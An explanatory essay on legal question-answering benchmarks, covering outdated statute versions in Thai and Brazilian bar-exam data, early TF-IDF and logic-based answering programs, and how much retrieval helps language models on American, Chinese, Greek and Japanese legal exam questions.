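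Akarajaradwong and colleagues also checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that just over half cite law that has since changed. Some of those decisions date from the 1930s, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast a new question set will become outdated. Their earlier benchmark is a better guide. They built it from the law of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations were out of date. They also looked at 53 legal benchmarks, including Bar Exam QA and JBE-QA. Nine identify which version of a statute an answer relies on, but none grades models on the version.

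### The Brazilian Ethics Code changed in 2016

The Brazilian data have the same problem, because the OAB replaced its Ethics Code during the years they cover. The old Code dates from February 1995. The copy from OAB (2024) has 66 articles and a note that Resolution 02/2015 revoked the Code. That resolution, printed with OAB's *Código de Ética e Disciplina da Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil* (2015), approved a new Code that would take effect 180 days after publication. It was published on 4 November 2015, so the new Code was due to take effect on 2 May 2016. In April 2016 the OAB postponed that date, and a note in OAB's *Código de Ética e Disciplina* (2015) gives the final date as 1 September 2016.

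The postponement is easy to overlook. Anyone who calculated the start date from the original resolution would wrongly apply the new Code to OAB's *XX Exame de Ordem Unificado* (2016), which candidates sat on 24 July, while the old Code was still in force. The first exam under the new Code was the 21st, held on 27 November 2016.

Delfino and colleagues say the Ethics Code has 66 articles. The new Code has at least 79, so they must have converted the old one, although their paper is from December 2017. The old Code was the right version for most of their data, but not for the sittings from November 2016 to July 2017, the latest exam they mention. At three sittings a year and ten ethics questions a sitting, that is about 30 questions. If the Code supports the same share of them as of the gold sample, about eight have no correct authority in the corpus.

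One likely example is the first question in a version of OAB's *XXI Exame de Ordem Unificado* (2016), about a lawyer called Kátia who does pro bono work and mentions it in public whenever she can. The 1995 Code has no rule on pro bono work. Its closest provision is article 31, which bans references to free services in lawyers' advertisements. A search of the 1995 Code could easily return that article and lead a system to apply a rule that was no longer in force.

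The damage to the 30-question gold set is probably small. Eight of its answers rest on the Ethics Code, and if they are spread evenly over the 22 exams, only about one comes from the last three sittings. The paper does not list the sittings for those eight questions, but the team's published table includes the year and edition of each exam, so a quick check would show how many come from the last three.

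The corpus needs both the old Code and the new one, with dates. Replacing the old Code throughout would do more harm than good, because most of the questions were written for the old rules and the same article number may now belong to a different rule. The corpus also needs dated versions of Law 8906. Torques warns readers that a 2016 law had changed article 15, on law firms, in the few months since the 18th exam.

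### A complete record

A record should keep the original Portuguese alongside any translation, as the question about the dismissed lawyer from OAB's *XVIII Exame de Ordem Unificado* (2015) shows. In option A, when a client revokes the lawyer's authority, this *não o desobriga*, "does not release him", from paying the agreed fees. Delfino and colleagues translated this as "not compel him to pay", which reverses the meaning and makes B look like the right answer. The example record below condenses the question and gives a new translation.

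| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Exam | 18th national exam, 29 November 2015, booklet type 1 (white), question 1 |
| Text | Pedro hires Paulo to sue Alexandre for harm to Pedro's animal. The court orders Alexandre to pay compensation, and sets the fees due to the winning side's lawyer at 10%. Alexandre appeals. Before the appeal is decided, Pedro revokes Paulo's authority to act and considers himself free of the fees agreed in their contract. Under the OAB Ethics Code, the revocation: |
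| Option A | does not release Pedro from paying the agreed fees |
| Option B | releases him from paying the agreed fees |
| Option C | releases him from both the agreed fees and the court-awarded fees |
| Option D | does not release him from the court-awarded fees, but releases him from the agreed fees |
| Key | A |
| Norm | OAB Code of Ethics and Discipline, 13 February 1995 |
| Article | 14, sufficient alone |
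| Text of the article | A client who revokes a lawyer's authority still owes the agreed fees. The lawyer also keeps the right to any court-awarded fees, in proportion to the work done. |
| Version date | Text in force on 29 November 2015 (Code in force from 1 March 1995 to 31 August 2016) |

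## Matching questions to articles by shared words

The correct option in the question about the dismissed lawyer uses almost the same words as article 14 of the old Ethics Code. Delfino and colleagues tested how well a program could answer questions using only this kind of resemblance. Their 2017 program compared word counts and used no grammar, dictionary or legal rules, so its results are a baseline that a more elaborate system ought to beat.

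### From word counts to a shortest path

The idea came from a Mexican paper, *Using Graphs for Shallow Question Answering on Legal Documents* (Monroy, Calvo and Gelbukh, 2008). It describes a program that finds the rules needed to answer questions about the National Polytechnic Institute, whose 26 sets of regulations contain 1,698 articles. One question was whether a student who graduates on grades alone can receive an honourable mention. Article 13 sets the grades required for this kind of graduation, and article 43 reserves the honourable mention for students who sit a final examination. Neither article answers the question alone, so the program looks for chains of similar articles that connect one half of a question to the other.

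Delfino and colleagues adapted this to multiple choice. They put every article in lower case and deleted punctuation and numbers. Optionally, they also deleted stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Each article then became a list of weights, one for every word in the collection. The weight is known as TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

weight of word *t* in article *d* = (*f* / *n*) × log(*N* / *N*ₜ)

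Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the article, *n* is the number of words in the article, *N* is the number of articles and *N*ₜ is the number of articles that contain the word. The fraction *f* / *n* is larger for words that occur often in the article. The logarithm is larger for words that occur in few articles, and it is zero for a word that occurs in all of them.

To compare two texts with weights *u* and *v*, the program computes their cosine similarity:

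cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ*u*ₜ*v*ₜ / (√Σ*u*ₜ² × √Σ*v*ₜ²)

Only words that occur in both texts add anything to the top of the fraction, and the bottom corrects for length. The result is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions and 0 when the texts share no word with any weight. (Because of the correction for length, *n* makes no difference to the result.)

The program cleans and weights the stem (the question without its options) and the four options in the same way, using the logarithms calculated from the articles. It then builds a graph, a network of nodes joined by edges, with one edge from the stem to each article and one from each article to each option. That makes five edges per article, or 1,620 for the 324 articles of the three ethics norms.

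The length of each edge is the "inverse cosine similarity", which could mean either 1/cos or the angle whose cosine is the similarity. Monroy and colleagues write of the inverse *value* of the similarity, so 1/cos is the natural reading. The choice matters to anyone rebuilding the method because it can change the answer. Suppose one article has a similarity of 0.9 with the stem and 0.1 with an option, while a more balanced article has 0.4 with both. The balanced article has the shorter total distance with 1/cos (5.0 against 11.1) but the longer one with angles (133° against 110°).

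Finally, the program looks for the shortest path from the stem to an option and returns the article on that path as the legal basis. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which starts at one node and works outwards, always settling the nearest remaining node next. This was useful in the Mexican graph, where a path could run through several articles. Delfino and colleagues left out the edges between articles, because a single article justified most of their answers. Every path therefore has exactly two edges, and the shortest distance to an option is

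min over all articles *a* of [distance(stem, *a*) + distance(*a*, option)].

So the search only adds two numbers for each article and keeps the smallest total. For four options and 324 articles, that takes 1,296 additions, and Dijkstra's algorithm is unnecessary. If *x* and *y* are the two similarities, minimizing 1/*x* + 1/*y* is the same as maximizing 2*xy* / (*x* + *y*). The F1 score combines precision and recall with the same formula, and in both cases one very low value makes the result low.

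Monroy and colleagues tested their graph on 21 questions that the institute's lawyer had answered. For 9 to 13 of them, depending on the settings, the graph found every article the lawyer had relied on. An ordinary cosine search did so for only 3 or 4. If that advantage came from the chains of articles, the Brazilian version lost it by simplifying the method. The Brazilian version also cannot return both articles for the three gold questions that have two.

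### An example with three articles

Suppose the whole of the law consists of these articles:

1. A lawyer may not manage a bank.
2. A client who dismisses a lawyer must pay the agreed fees.
3. A lawyer may not advertise fees to a client.

The stem is "A client dismisses a lawyer". Option A is "The client must pay the agreed fees" and option B is "The lawyer may advertise the fees".

After the removal of stop words, "lawyer" is in all three articles, so its weight is log(3/3) = 0. "Client" and "fees" are each in two articles and get log(3/2) = 0.405. Every other word is in only one and gets log 3 = 1.099. (These figures leave out the division by *n*, which cancels.)

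The stem shares "client" and "dismisses" with article 2. The top of the cosine is 0.405² + 1.099² = 1.371. The bottom is 1.171 for the stem times 1.987 for the article, or 2.327. The similarity is therefore 0.589 and the distance is 1/0.589 = 1.70. The other distances follow in the same way, with totals computed before rounding:

| Article | Stem to article | Article to A | Total for A | Article to B | Total for B |
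|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no link | no link | none | no link | none |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.20 | **2.90** | 14.16 | 15.85 |
| 3 | 8.83 | 6.24 | 15.07 | 1.06 | 9.89 |

The smallest total is 2.90, so the program answers A and cites article 2, which is right. Option B is very close to article 3, but article 3 has little in common with the stem. Article 1 drops out because the only word it shares with the stem and option B has no weight.

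### Three experiments on 30 ethics questions

Delfino and colleagues ran the program on their 30 gold questions. In the most ambitious experiment, they gave it each question's stem and four options, along with the articles of the norm that contained the answer. It chose the right option 10 times, and for eight of those it also gave the right article.

Ten right answers are weak evidence of any ability to choose between options. Guessing would get 7.5 right on average, and 10 or more about 20% of the time. Human candidates average about 65% on ethics, their best subject. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the eight answers with the right article, since a program that picked both the option and the article at random would almost never get even one.

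The team then made the task easier by giving the program the correct option and asking only for the article. The program found the right article for 21 of the 30 questions when it searched only the right norm, and for 18 (60%) when it searched all three norms together. Random choice would find fewer than one in either case. With so few questions, the true rate for the three-norm search could be from about 42% to 75%.

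The path from the stem to the correct option is the same whether or not the other three options are in the graph. If the settings were also the same in both experiments, the program's best path to the correct option already went through the right article on 21 questions in the first experiment. The program chose the correct option on eight of those questions and missed it on the other 13 because another option was as close to the stem or closer.

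Wrong options often closely match the wording of an article because examiners write them in legal language. In the question about the three graduates, option D lists public bodies, state-controlled companies and firms with public concessions, much as a statute would. The correct option, C, is mostly three people's names and some general words about posts and practice. D may well match the article on impediments better than C matches article 28.

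### Names and the word "not"

Some options tie exactly, such as the two that differ only in the names Rodrigo and Bibiana, which probably appear in no article. When a word appears in no article, *N*ₜ is 0 and the formula would divide by zero, so Delfino and colleagues set the word's weight to 0. Without the names, the two options have identical weights, so they are the same distance from every article.

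Giving names some weight would not help. The facts that distinguish the two candidates, such as their ages, are in the stem, and the graph has no edge between the stem and the options. The program compares the stem and the options only with the law, so it cannot connect "Rodrigo" in an option with what the stem says about him.

Negation causes the other kind of tie. Suppose the example above had an option C, "The client does not have to pay the agreed fees". If "not" is on the list of stop words, A and C are left with the same four words, so both total 2.90.

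Keeping "not" breaks the tie, but only because of how article 2 is worded. In the example, "not" would have a weight of 0.405, because articles 1 and 3 contain it. Article 2 does not, so C moves slightly further away, to 2.93, and A is the closer answer. But the drafters could have expressed the same rule as "a client who dismisses a lawyer is not free of the agreed fees". All three articles would then contain "not", so its weight would fall to zero and A and C would tie again. In a larger collection, where some articles lack the word, "not" would keep some weight and count in favour of C, the wrong answer.

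In the real question about the dismissed lawyer, *não* ("not") appears in both the correct option and article 14, so keeping the word should favour the right answer, though only because of how the article happens to be worded. Option D is even harder because it says that the client still owes the court-awarded fees but is free of the agreed ones, and a list of word weights does not show which fees the "not" applies to.

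The paper does not report how many questions ended in a tie or how the team scored ties. If ties counted as failures, the comparison with guessing slightly understates the program's performance, because someone guessing always gives an answer.

### Replacing words with meanings

A program that compares words also fails to match related words. In a question from the 17th exam, one option is that a company's founding documents must contain a lawyer's *visto*, or signature. Article 1 of Law 8906 uses the corresponding verb, *visar*, and the program treats the two as unrelated.

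In *Using OpenWordnet-PT for Question Answering on Legal Domain*, Delfino, Cuconato and colleagues (2018) tried to fix this with a wordnet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms and records relations between the sets. Software assigned each word a weighted list of possible meanings, and the program then calculated TF-IDF and the shortest path from meanings instead of words. For comparison, the team also reran the word-based program with all three norms.

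| Version | Norms searched | Right option | Right option and article | Right article when given the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, 2017 | The right one | 10 | 8 | 21 |
| Words, 2017 | All three | not tested | not tested | 18 |
| Words, 2018 | All three | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Meanings, 2018 | All three | 14 | 11 | 17 |

Guessing would produce 14 or more right answers less than 1% of the time, and 12 or more about 5% of the time. These scores are better evidence than the original 10 that the method can choose correct options. The comparison between words and meanings is inconclusive, because the version with meanings gained two answers and lost one in each of the other columns. Delfino and colleagues write that it did not improve considerably on their earlier work.

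The word-based program did better in 2018 with more articles to search, which is odd because a larger collection also contains more wrong articles to match. Adding articles changes *N* and *N*ₜ, and so every weight, which could explain part of the improvement. The 2018 paper gives no explanation. Anyone who rebuilds the program should test it on both the smaller and larger collections, with and without stop words, before treating either score as the baseline.

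The meanings may have helped so little because of how the program used them. The wordnet can record that a signature is the result of signing, but the two are still separate meanings with separate weights. This relation helps the software decide which sense of a word applies, but in the formula given in the paper, it doesn't increase the similarity between a text with "sign" and a text with "signature".

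Numbers also made options hard to tell apart. In a question from the 15th exam, the power to punish a disciplinary offence expires after five years in one option and after three in another. The relevant article contains both numbers, so both options match it almost equally well. The team's slides for the 2018 paper also report no improvement on options that differ by the word "not".

The wordnet also lacked many legal words, such as *cartório* (a notary's office), which the team added. *Linguistic Legal Concept Extraction in Portuguese* (2018) continued this work and found that 190 of the 727 different nouns in Law 8906 had no meaning in the database. Translating the American legal terms in the English wordnet helped little, because some, such as "blue sky law", have no equivalent in Brazilian law. Filling the gaps would help with vocabulary, but the team left detecting contradictions between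 passages for future work.

### Deriving the answer in logic

To handle negation, Delfino and colleagues proposed using a formal logic called iALC. It is a description logic, a type of logic that sorts individuals into categories called concepts. The notation *a* : C means that the individual *a* belongs to concept C, C ⊑ D means that everything in C is also in D, and ¬C is the negation of C. Rademaker and Haeusler (2014), in *An Intuitionisticaly based Description Logic*, describe iALC as designed for legal knowledge. They prove that its rules are sound and complete, meaning that the rules can derive every conclusion that follows from the premises and no others.

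The individuals in iALC are valid legal statements, not people. Some statements precede others. For example, "Ana is liable" precedes "Ana signed a selling contract" because the contract is valid only if she is liable. The "i" stands for intuitionistic, which affects negation. In classical logic, any statement outside a concept belongs to its negation, but in iALC it belongs only if every statement that comes after it is also outside the concept. According to Alkmim and colleagues (2022), this lets rules that look contradictory coexist without conflict. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) also ties this form of negation to the choice of legal statements as individuals.

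Article 28 turns into short formulas. Item VIII, on managers of financial institutions, becomes Financial ⊑ ¬Lawyer, item V becomes Police ⊑ ¬Lawyer, and item I, on heads of the executive, becomes ChiefCouncil ⊑ ¬Lawyer. Let *lual* be the legal statement that Luana practises law. The derivation for her is:

1. *lual* : Financial (the stem makes her a bank manager)
2. Financial ⊑ ¬Lawyer (article 28, item VIII)
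3. *lual* : ¬Lawyer (from 1 and 2)
4. *lual* : Lawyer (assumed for the sake of argument)
5. Contradiction (from 3 and 4)
6. ¬(*lual* : Lawyer) (the assumption was false)

The same six steps work for Bruno with Police and for Leonardo with ChiefCouncil. Together the three conclusions give option C and rule out the other options, each of which would let one of the graduates practise. Every step in the derivation is also valid in classical logic, so this question does not show whether the intuitionistic part of iALC is needed.

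The proof that Delfino and colleagues printed puts Luana, a bank manager, in the category Police. The conclusion is still correct because article 28 bars both bank managers and police officers, and software that checked only the logical steps would accept it. But the proof would cite the wrong legal basis, item V, which covers police officers.

A second, more serious misprint omits the negation sign from one formula for item V, giving Police ⊑ Lawyer alongside Lawyer ⊑ ¬Police. Bruno is a policeman, so the first formula implies that he is a lawyer, and the second then implies that he is not a policeman. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a program with these two formulas could prove all four options. Two misprints in a one-page example, by people who helped develop the logic, suggest how hard it would be to write out the law for 17 subjects correctly.

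The logic is also used only after a person has done most of the work. A person read the stem, knew that a mayor heads an executive and that a military policeman is police, picked article 28 and wrote the formulas. Delfino and colleagues had no program for any of these steps, so iALC answered no exam questions automatically in their experiments. They argued, reasonably, that one can judge whether a logic suits the law before having a way to translate text into it.

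Lists cause a further difficulty. If Pedro's work as an accountant is not on the list in article 28, iALC cannot derive a prohibition, but that does not prove that he may practise. To prove that, someone has to add a formula expressing that the list is complete.

Alkmim, Haeusler and Rademaker (2018) extended the project in *Utilizing iALC to Formalize the Brazilian OAB Exam*, and work on the logic continued in 2022. By then other researchers were turning to language models, which don't need logical formulas. Nogueira and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, presented a test with 105 questions from the OAB's written stage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed most of the exams, according to the data set's page, *OAB-Bench*.

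### Trained models on Chinese questions

The Brazilian programs did not learn from examples, and 30 questions would have been far too few to learn from. *JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used 26,365 questions for China's national judicial examination, which future lawyers and judges must pass. About 2,700 came from past papers and the rest from practice exercises on websites, so about nine in ten are not official exam questions. Each question has four options, and about half the questions have more than one correct option.

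The models also had access to 79,433 paragraphs from an exam preparation book and Chinese legal provisions. A classifier picked the two most likely of 15 topics for each question. For each answer option, an ordinary search engine then retrieved 18 paragraphs, six from each topic and six from the legal provisions. The team trained seven neural models on part of the question set to choose an answer using these paragraphs. People with and without legal training took the same test with the same paragraphs.

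| | One correct option | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 6.7% |
| Best model | 46.5% | 28.6% |
| People without legal training | 70.0% | 64.2% |
| Legal professionals | 84.1% | 81.1% |

The random score in the last column is so low because there are 15 possible sets of correct options and only an exact match counts. The models clearly beat chance, but people who knew no law did more than twice as well from the same texts. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness was reasoning. The untrained readers also had general knowledge to draw on, which probably explains some of the gap. The paper does not report how many people took part.

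Legal training made little difference on questions about concepts, where professionals scored 77% and others 71%. It made more difference on questions with a case to analyse, where the scores were 85% and 58%. The researchers think this is because the search often missed paragraphs that a professional could supply from memory.

The researchers checked the search by hand on 377 questions. It found all the relevant paragraphs for 46% of them, some for 36% and none for 19%. Co-matching, one of the stronger models, answered 31.7% of questions correctly when the search found all the relevant paragraphs, 26.8% when it found some and 29.8% when it found none. With so few questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The model seems to have made almost no use of the retrieved paragraphs, and its correct answers presumably came from patterns in the questions and options.

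Giving Co-matching more text also had little effect. On concept questions with one correct option, its score rose from 30.1% to 39.6% as the number of paragraphs from each source went from one to six. It reached 40.7% at 12 paragraphs and stayed there at 24.

The annotators judged that simple word matching played a part in 66% of the concept questions but only 24% of the case questions. About two thirds of the case questions required several steps of reasoning. In one, Bob steals cash and a laptop on 27 February 2003, his sixteenth birthday, and kills a witness as he escapes. Under the rule in the retrieved paragraphs, a person reaches an age only on the day after the birthday, so Bob is still 15 and too young to be guilty of theft or robbery. He is guilty only of intentional homicide. Most of the models chose all four options: robbery, theft, homicide and no crime.

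## Separating failures to find the law from failures to apply it

In the Chinese tests, hand checks on 377 questions suggested that a model did no better when its search had found the relevant law than when the search had missed it. A cheaper way to look for this problem is to put the same questions to a model three times and change only the legal text that comes with them:

- Closed-book: no legal text.
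- Retrieved: whatever a search program found.
- Gold condition: the gold authority, as if the search had been perfect.

The difference between the closed-book and gold scores is roughly the most that a perfect search could add. The share of this gap that a real search closes is

share of gap closed = (retrieved − closed-book) / (gold − closed-book).

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right closed-book, 60 with retrieved text and 70 in the gold condition. The search has provided 10 of the 20 points available from finding the right text, and a better search could add the other 10. Fixing the remaining 30 wrong answers would require better reasoning or, in a few cases, a better answer key.

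The share is a ratio of two differences, so a handful of questions can swing it wildly when the gap is small. It is negative if the retrieved text misleads the model more often than it helps. A model that memorised the questions in training will also have a high closed-book score, which makes search look less useful than it is. And totals hide answers that change in opposite directions, so it is worth keeping the results for each question:

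| Closed-book | Retrieved | Gold | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | right | The search missed the law |
| wrong | right | right | The search found what the model lacked |
| right | wrong | right | The retrieved text misled the model |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | The model could not apply the law, or the question is flawed |

### American questions share few words with the law

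Zheng and colleagues ran this design on Bar Exam QA, their set of about 3,000 American questions. They also used TF-IDF, as the early Brazilian programs did, to measure how similar the wording of each question was to that of its gold passage. The average similarity was 0.07, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 on four other sets, two of general-knowledge questions and two of court decisions.

The question about the private-school teacher shows why the American figure is so low. It has more than 200 words on free textbooks, tuition fees, a three-year contract and a lecture against school uniforms, then asks what will happen if the teacher sues over "his constitutional rights". The gold passage covers the Fourteenth Amendment, the Due Process Clause and whether a private body performs public functions. Candidates have to work out which rule the story is about, but a program that matches words cannot,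 because the question mentions neither the amendment nor the clause and the passage doesn't mention uniforms or textbooks.

The standard program for searching by shared words is BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF. It gives each passage a score by adding up, for every word *t* in the question,

idf(*t*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*)).

Here idf(*t*) is larger for rarer words, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and *L* is the passage's length divided by the average length. The constants *k* and *b* are often about 1.2 and 0.75. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs ten times then counts only 1.96 times as much as a word that occurs once, so repetition alone can't move a passage far up the ranking. But a passage still gets no credit for using a synonym of the word.

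Dense search can match two texts that have no words in common. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give related texts similar embeddings. The program then compares the embeddings by cosine similarity.

Zheng and colleagues compared BM25 with several dense models, including E5-large-v2. The figures below are recall@10 in percent. For the housing questions, from their companion set on American housing statutes, a retrieval counts as successful if the first ten results include at least one relevant statute.

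| Question set | BM25 | E5-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar Exam QA | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Housing statutes | 40.8 | 50.6 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 40.4 | 68.7 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 32.7 | 56.2 |
| COLIEE (Canadian case law) | 38.1 | 32.7 |
| CLERC (American case law) | 11.8 | 6.8 |

Lexical similarity is only a rough guide to these results. The housing questions average 0.09, barely higher than the bar questions, but each search covers only one state's statutes. CLERC averages 0.26 but is nearly as hard as the bar questions, perhaps because its searches must find whole court decisions.

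BM25's results also differ greatly between the two parts of Bar Exam QA. It found the gold passage for 7.7% of the Barbri practice questions but only 0.75% of the old MBE questions (nine out of 1,195). The Barbri passages are answer explanations, so they often repeat words from the question's story, such as "school" and "private", while the passages for the old MBE questions are general statements of law. The 0.75% figure probably understates how often BM25 found the right law, because equally good statements of the same rule count as misses.

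### Naming the rule before searching

If a question lacks the words used in the law, a language model can add them before the search, a technique called query expansion. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 identify the key legal issue in each question and write the rule that applied, then searched with the question and this text together.

For the teacher, a useful expansion would be that the Due Process Clause restrains the state and leaves private conduct alone, unless the private party performs an exclusively public function or the state is heavily involved. That is close to the wording of the gold passage, so even BM25 now has something to match. The researchers also tried two simpler prompts, one for a paraphrase of the question and one for a step-by-step answer. Recall@10 on Bar Exam QA was:

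| Search text | BM25 | E5-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| With a paraphrase | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| With a step-by-step answer | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| With the issue and rule | 11.3 | 15.9 |

Paraphrasing didn't help because it only restates the story. Naming the issue and rule more than doubled recall for both programs, but the gold passage was still missing from the first ten results for more than five in six questions. Even in the first thousand results, BM25 with this expansion found it for only 48% of questions.

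An expansion can help the search even when it gets the law wrong, because the search uses its vocabulary and ignores its conclusion. In an example from the paper, a newspaper prints true statements about rumours surrounding a woman's birth, and she sues for invasion of privacy. GPT-3.5 correctly named the relevant claim, public disclosure of private facts, but suggested that truth might be a defence. The gold passage gives the opposite rule. Letting a model answer from an expansion is riskier. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received GPT-3.5's rules in place of a real passage, its accuracy fell from 49.7% to 47.9%.

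A gain from expansion doesn't prove that a question needs legal reasoning, though. Zheng and colleagues found that expansion usually helped dense search less on the general-knowledge sets, but BM25's recall on Natural Questions rose from 40% to 57% when they added step-by-step answers. One of those questions is where the bowling hall of fame is located. A model that knows the answer will write "Arlington, Texas", and BM25 can then search for those words.

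It is also unclear whether expansion helps the strongest search model in the study, E5-mistral-7b. The paper reports that the model's recall on the whole set was 15.3% without expansion and 14.0% with it. But the 15.3% is inconsistent with the paper's figures for the two parts of the set, 3.3% on the old MBE questions and 11.9% on the Barbri questions, because an average cannot be higher than both. Recalculating from the two parts gives about 8.4% without expansion and 9.4% with it, which is a small gain instead of a loss.

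Word search benefits in Greek law too. *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026) links 283 Greek bar questions to the articles cited in their official solutions, from a pool of 6,308 articles. Dense search did far better than BM25 when both used the original questions. Having a language model reformulate the question narrowed the gap and helped both methods discard irrelevant facts. The other changes the researchers tried, including translation into English and tuning BM25's constants, helped word search far less. Several rounds of reformulation gave BM25 the best results at the very top of the ranking but required much more computation.

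### What models did with the right passage

Finding the passage turned out to be the smaller part of the American problem. GPT-4o-mini answered 49.7% of the questions in Bar Exam QA correctly closed-book, 50.2% with a retrieved passage and 62.8% in the gold condition. Retrieval therefore closed

(50.2 − 49.7) / (62.8 − 49.7) ≈ 4%

of the gap. The gain from retrieval is about 15 questions out of 3,000, so chance could easily account for it. The true share could be zero or as high as about a fifth.

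The gold score matters more. The model answered about 50 of every 100 questions correctly with no help and about 63 with the gold passage. Better search cannot fix the remaining 37 errors unless the annotators chose the wrong passages. Llama 3 70B, a larger open-weight model, did somewhat better, scoring 52.2% closed-book and 68.8% with the gold passage.

Even these gold scores probably overstate how well the models apply the law. About 60% of the questions come from Barbri, whose gold passages, like the teacher's, often apply the rule to the facts as well as stating it. A model can then find the answer by matching the explanation to an option, with little legal reasoning.

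A passage with only the rule would presumably lower the gold score, but Zheng and colleagues do not report separate answering scores for the Barbri questions, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the gold score with bare rules were 57%, the share of the gap closed would rise from 4% to 7%, which is still very little, and even more of the wrong answers would be failures to apply the law.

They also tested a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, which scored 37.8% closed-book and 57.4% in the gold condition. With the top passage from BM25 and expansion, it scored 42.8%, which closes about a quarter of the gap. This search put the gold passage first for only 3.4% of questions. If only gold passages helped, the gain should have been about 0.7 points (3.4% of the 19.6-point gap), but it was 5. Most of the improvement must have come from passages that the annotators hadn't chosen.

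Passages other than the gold passage can also help a model answer, so low recall on a common-law question set is weak evidence that a search has failed. The answering scores are a better test. Zheng and colleagues argue that a ten-point improvement in retrieval can add at most two points for this model, because the gold passage adds only 20, but that limit holds only if every other passage is useless.

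Live web search doesn't seem to help GPT-4o-mini much either. *L-MARS* (2025) tested it on 594 questions from the same set. The model got 328 right closed-book, 332 with one search service and 323 with another. Differences of four or five questions are well within chance. The paper had no gold condition, so the share of the gap that search closes is unknown.

The same model's results were very different on the housing questions. It scored 48.2% closed-book, slightly worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Retrieved statutes raised this to 71.7%, and the gold statutes to 78.0%, so retrieval closed 79% of the gap. A typical housing question asks whether eviction records are public by default in a given state. It has no story to interpret, and the statute often contains something close to the answer. GPT-4o-mini could evidently use retrieved law when the text answered the question fairly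 directly.

A correct answer in the gold condition doesn't prove that the model used the passage. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models legal passages with Bar Exam QA questions and had them explain their answers. A separate program then checked whether the supplied text supported each explanation. It found support for the explanations of only 32.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers. This rose to 67.6% after training that rewarded supported explanations as well as correct answers.

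The published rates imply that the model's accuracy rose only from about 57% to 61%, so the training mostly changed the explanations. Some of that change may be superficial, because the same kind of automatic score was used to reward the model during training and to measure the final results. Still, the original figure suggests that the model remembered or guessed many of its correct answers.

GPT-4o-mini and the three Llama models all date from 2024. Nobody seems to have published results for a 2026 frontier model in all three conditions on Bar Exam QA. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models on broader groups of legal tests. The models score about 48–54% on information retrieval and 67–78% on reasoning, but these scores come from different tests with different scales, so they don't show whether finding the law or applying it is now harder.

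### Why retrieval worked better in Japan

Shin ran the three conditions in October 2026 on 511 true/false statements about the Japanese Civil Code. Accuracy was 64.8% closed-book, 79.5% with retrieved text and 80.6% with the gold articles. Retrieval therefore closed 93% of the gap between closed-book and gold-article accuracy.

Shin prefers the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which does not reward a model for leaning towards "true". Let *TP* and *TN* be the numbers of true and false statements that the model judges correctly, *FP* the false statements it accepts and *FN* the true ones it rejects. Then

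MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

A perfect Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A model that always answers "true" also gets 0 by convention, although its F1 score could be fairly high. The MCC was 0.314 closed-book, 0.598 with retrieval and 0.641 with gold articles, so retrieval closed 87% of the gap between the closed-book and gold-article scores.

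On either measure, a better search would have found little more. The model reached only about six more correct verdicts with the gold articles than with the retrieved ones. Even with the gold articles, it misjudged about 99 of the 511 statements, or about one in five.

Part of the success comes from the design of the search. It pools results from BM25 and a dense model, and a third model reranks them. It also looks up any article that the question cites by number. On full exam questions, it searches separately for each lettered statement, since five statements on one topic often depend on different articles. A simpler version, without the lookup or the separate searches, put a gold article in its first three results for 89% of the 511 Civil Code statements. It also added 17 to 25 points to the model's scores on full exam papers.

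The nature of the questions probably matters more. The 2026 paper includes the false statement that a person who manages someone else's affairs without being asked need only take the same care as with their own property. (The law requires a higher standard of care.) The statement uses the Civil Code's term for this situation, *jimu kanri*, so a word search finds the right part of the code. The American teacher's story contains no such term. Zheng and colleagues found that Japanese Civil Code questions in English translation had about the same lexical similarity to their articles as the Canadian cases did, which is roughly four times the figure for Bar Exam QA.

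A code is also smaller and better organized than the American corpus, where many passages restate the same rules. Shin's model is about two years newer than GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini closed 79% of the gap on housing statutes, so its age can't be the main reason it closed only 4% on the bar exam.

Nor is the contrast simply one between countries. Shin also used LawQA-JP, a set of 140 four-option questions on specialised Japanese statutes, where a version of the search closed only about half the gap:

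| Questions | Model | Closed-book | Retrieved | Gold | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar Exam QA | GPT-4o-mini | 49.7% | 50.2% | 62.8% | 4% |
| Bar Exam QA | Llama 3 8B | 37.8% | 42.8% | 57.4% | 25% |
| American housing statutes | GPT-4o-mini | 48.2% | 71.7% | 78.0% | 79% |
| Japanese Civil Code | Shin's model | 64.8% | 79.5% | 80.6% | 93% |
| LawQA-JP | Shin's model | 58.0% | 77.0% | 93.6% | 53% |

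On LawQA-JP the model was right 94% of the time once it had the correct article, so finding the law was the main difficulty. On the Civil Code statements, the main difficulty was applying the law. Anyone trying to improve a legal AI system needs to know which difficulty is the main one, and this can't be determined from a single score measured with retrieval.

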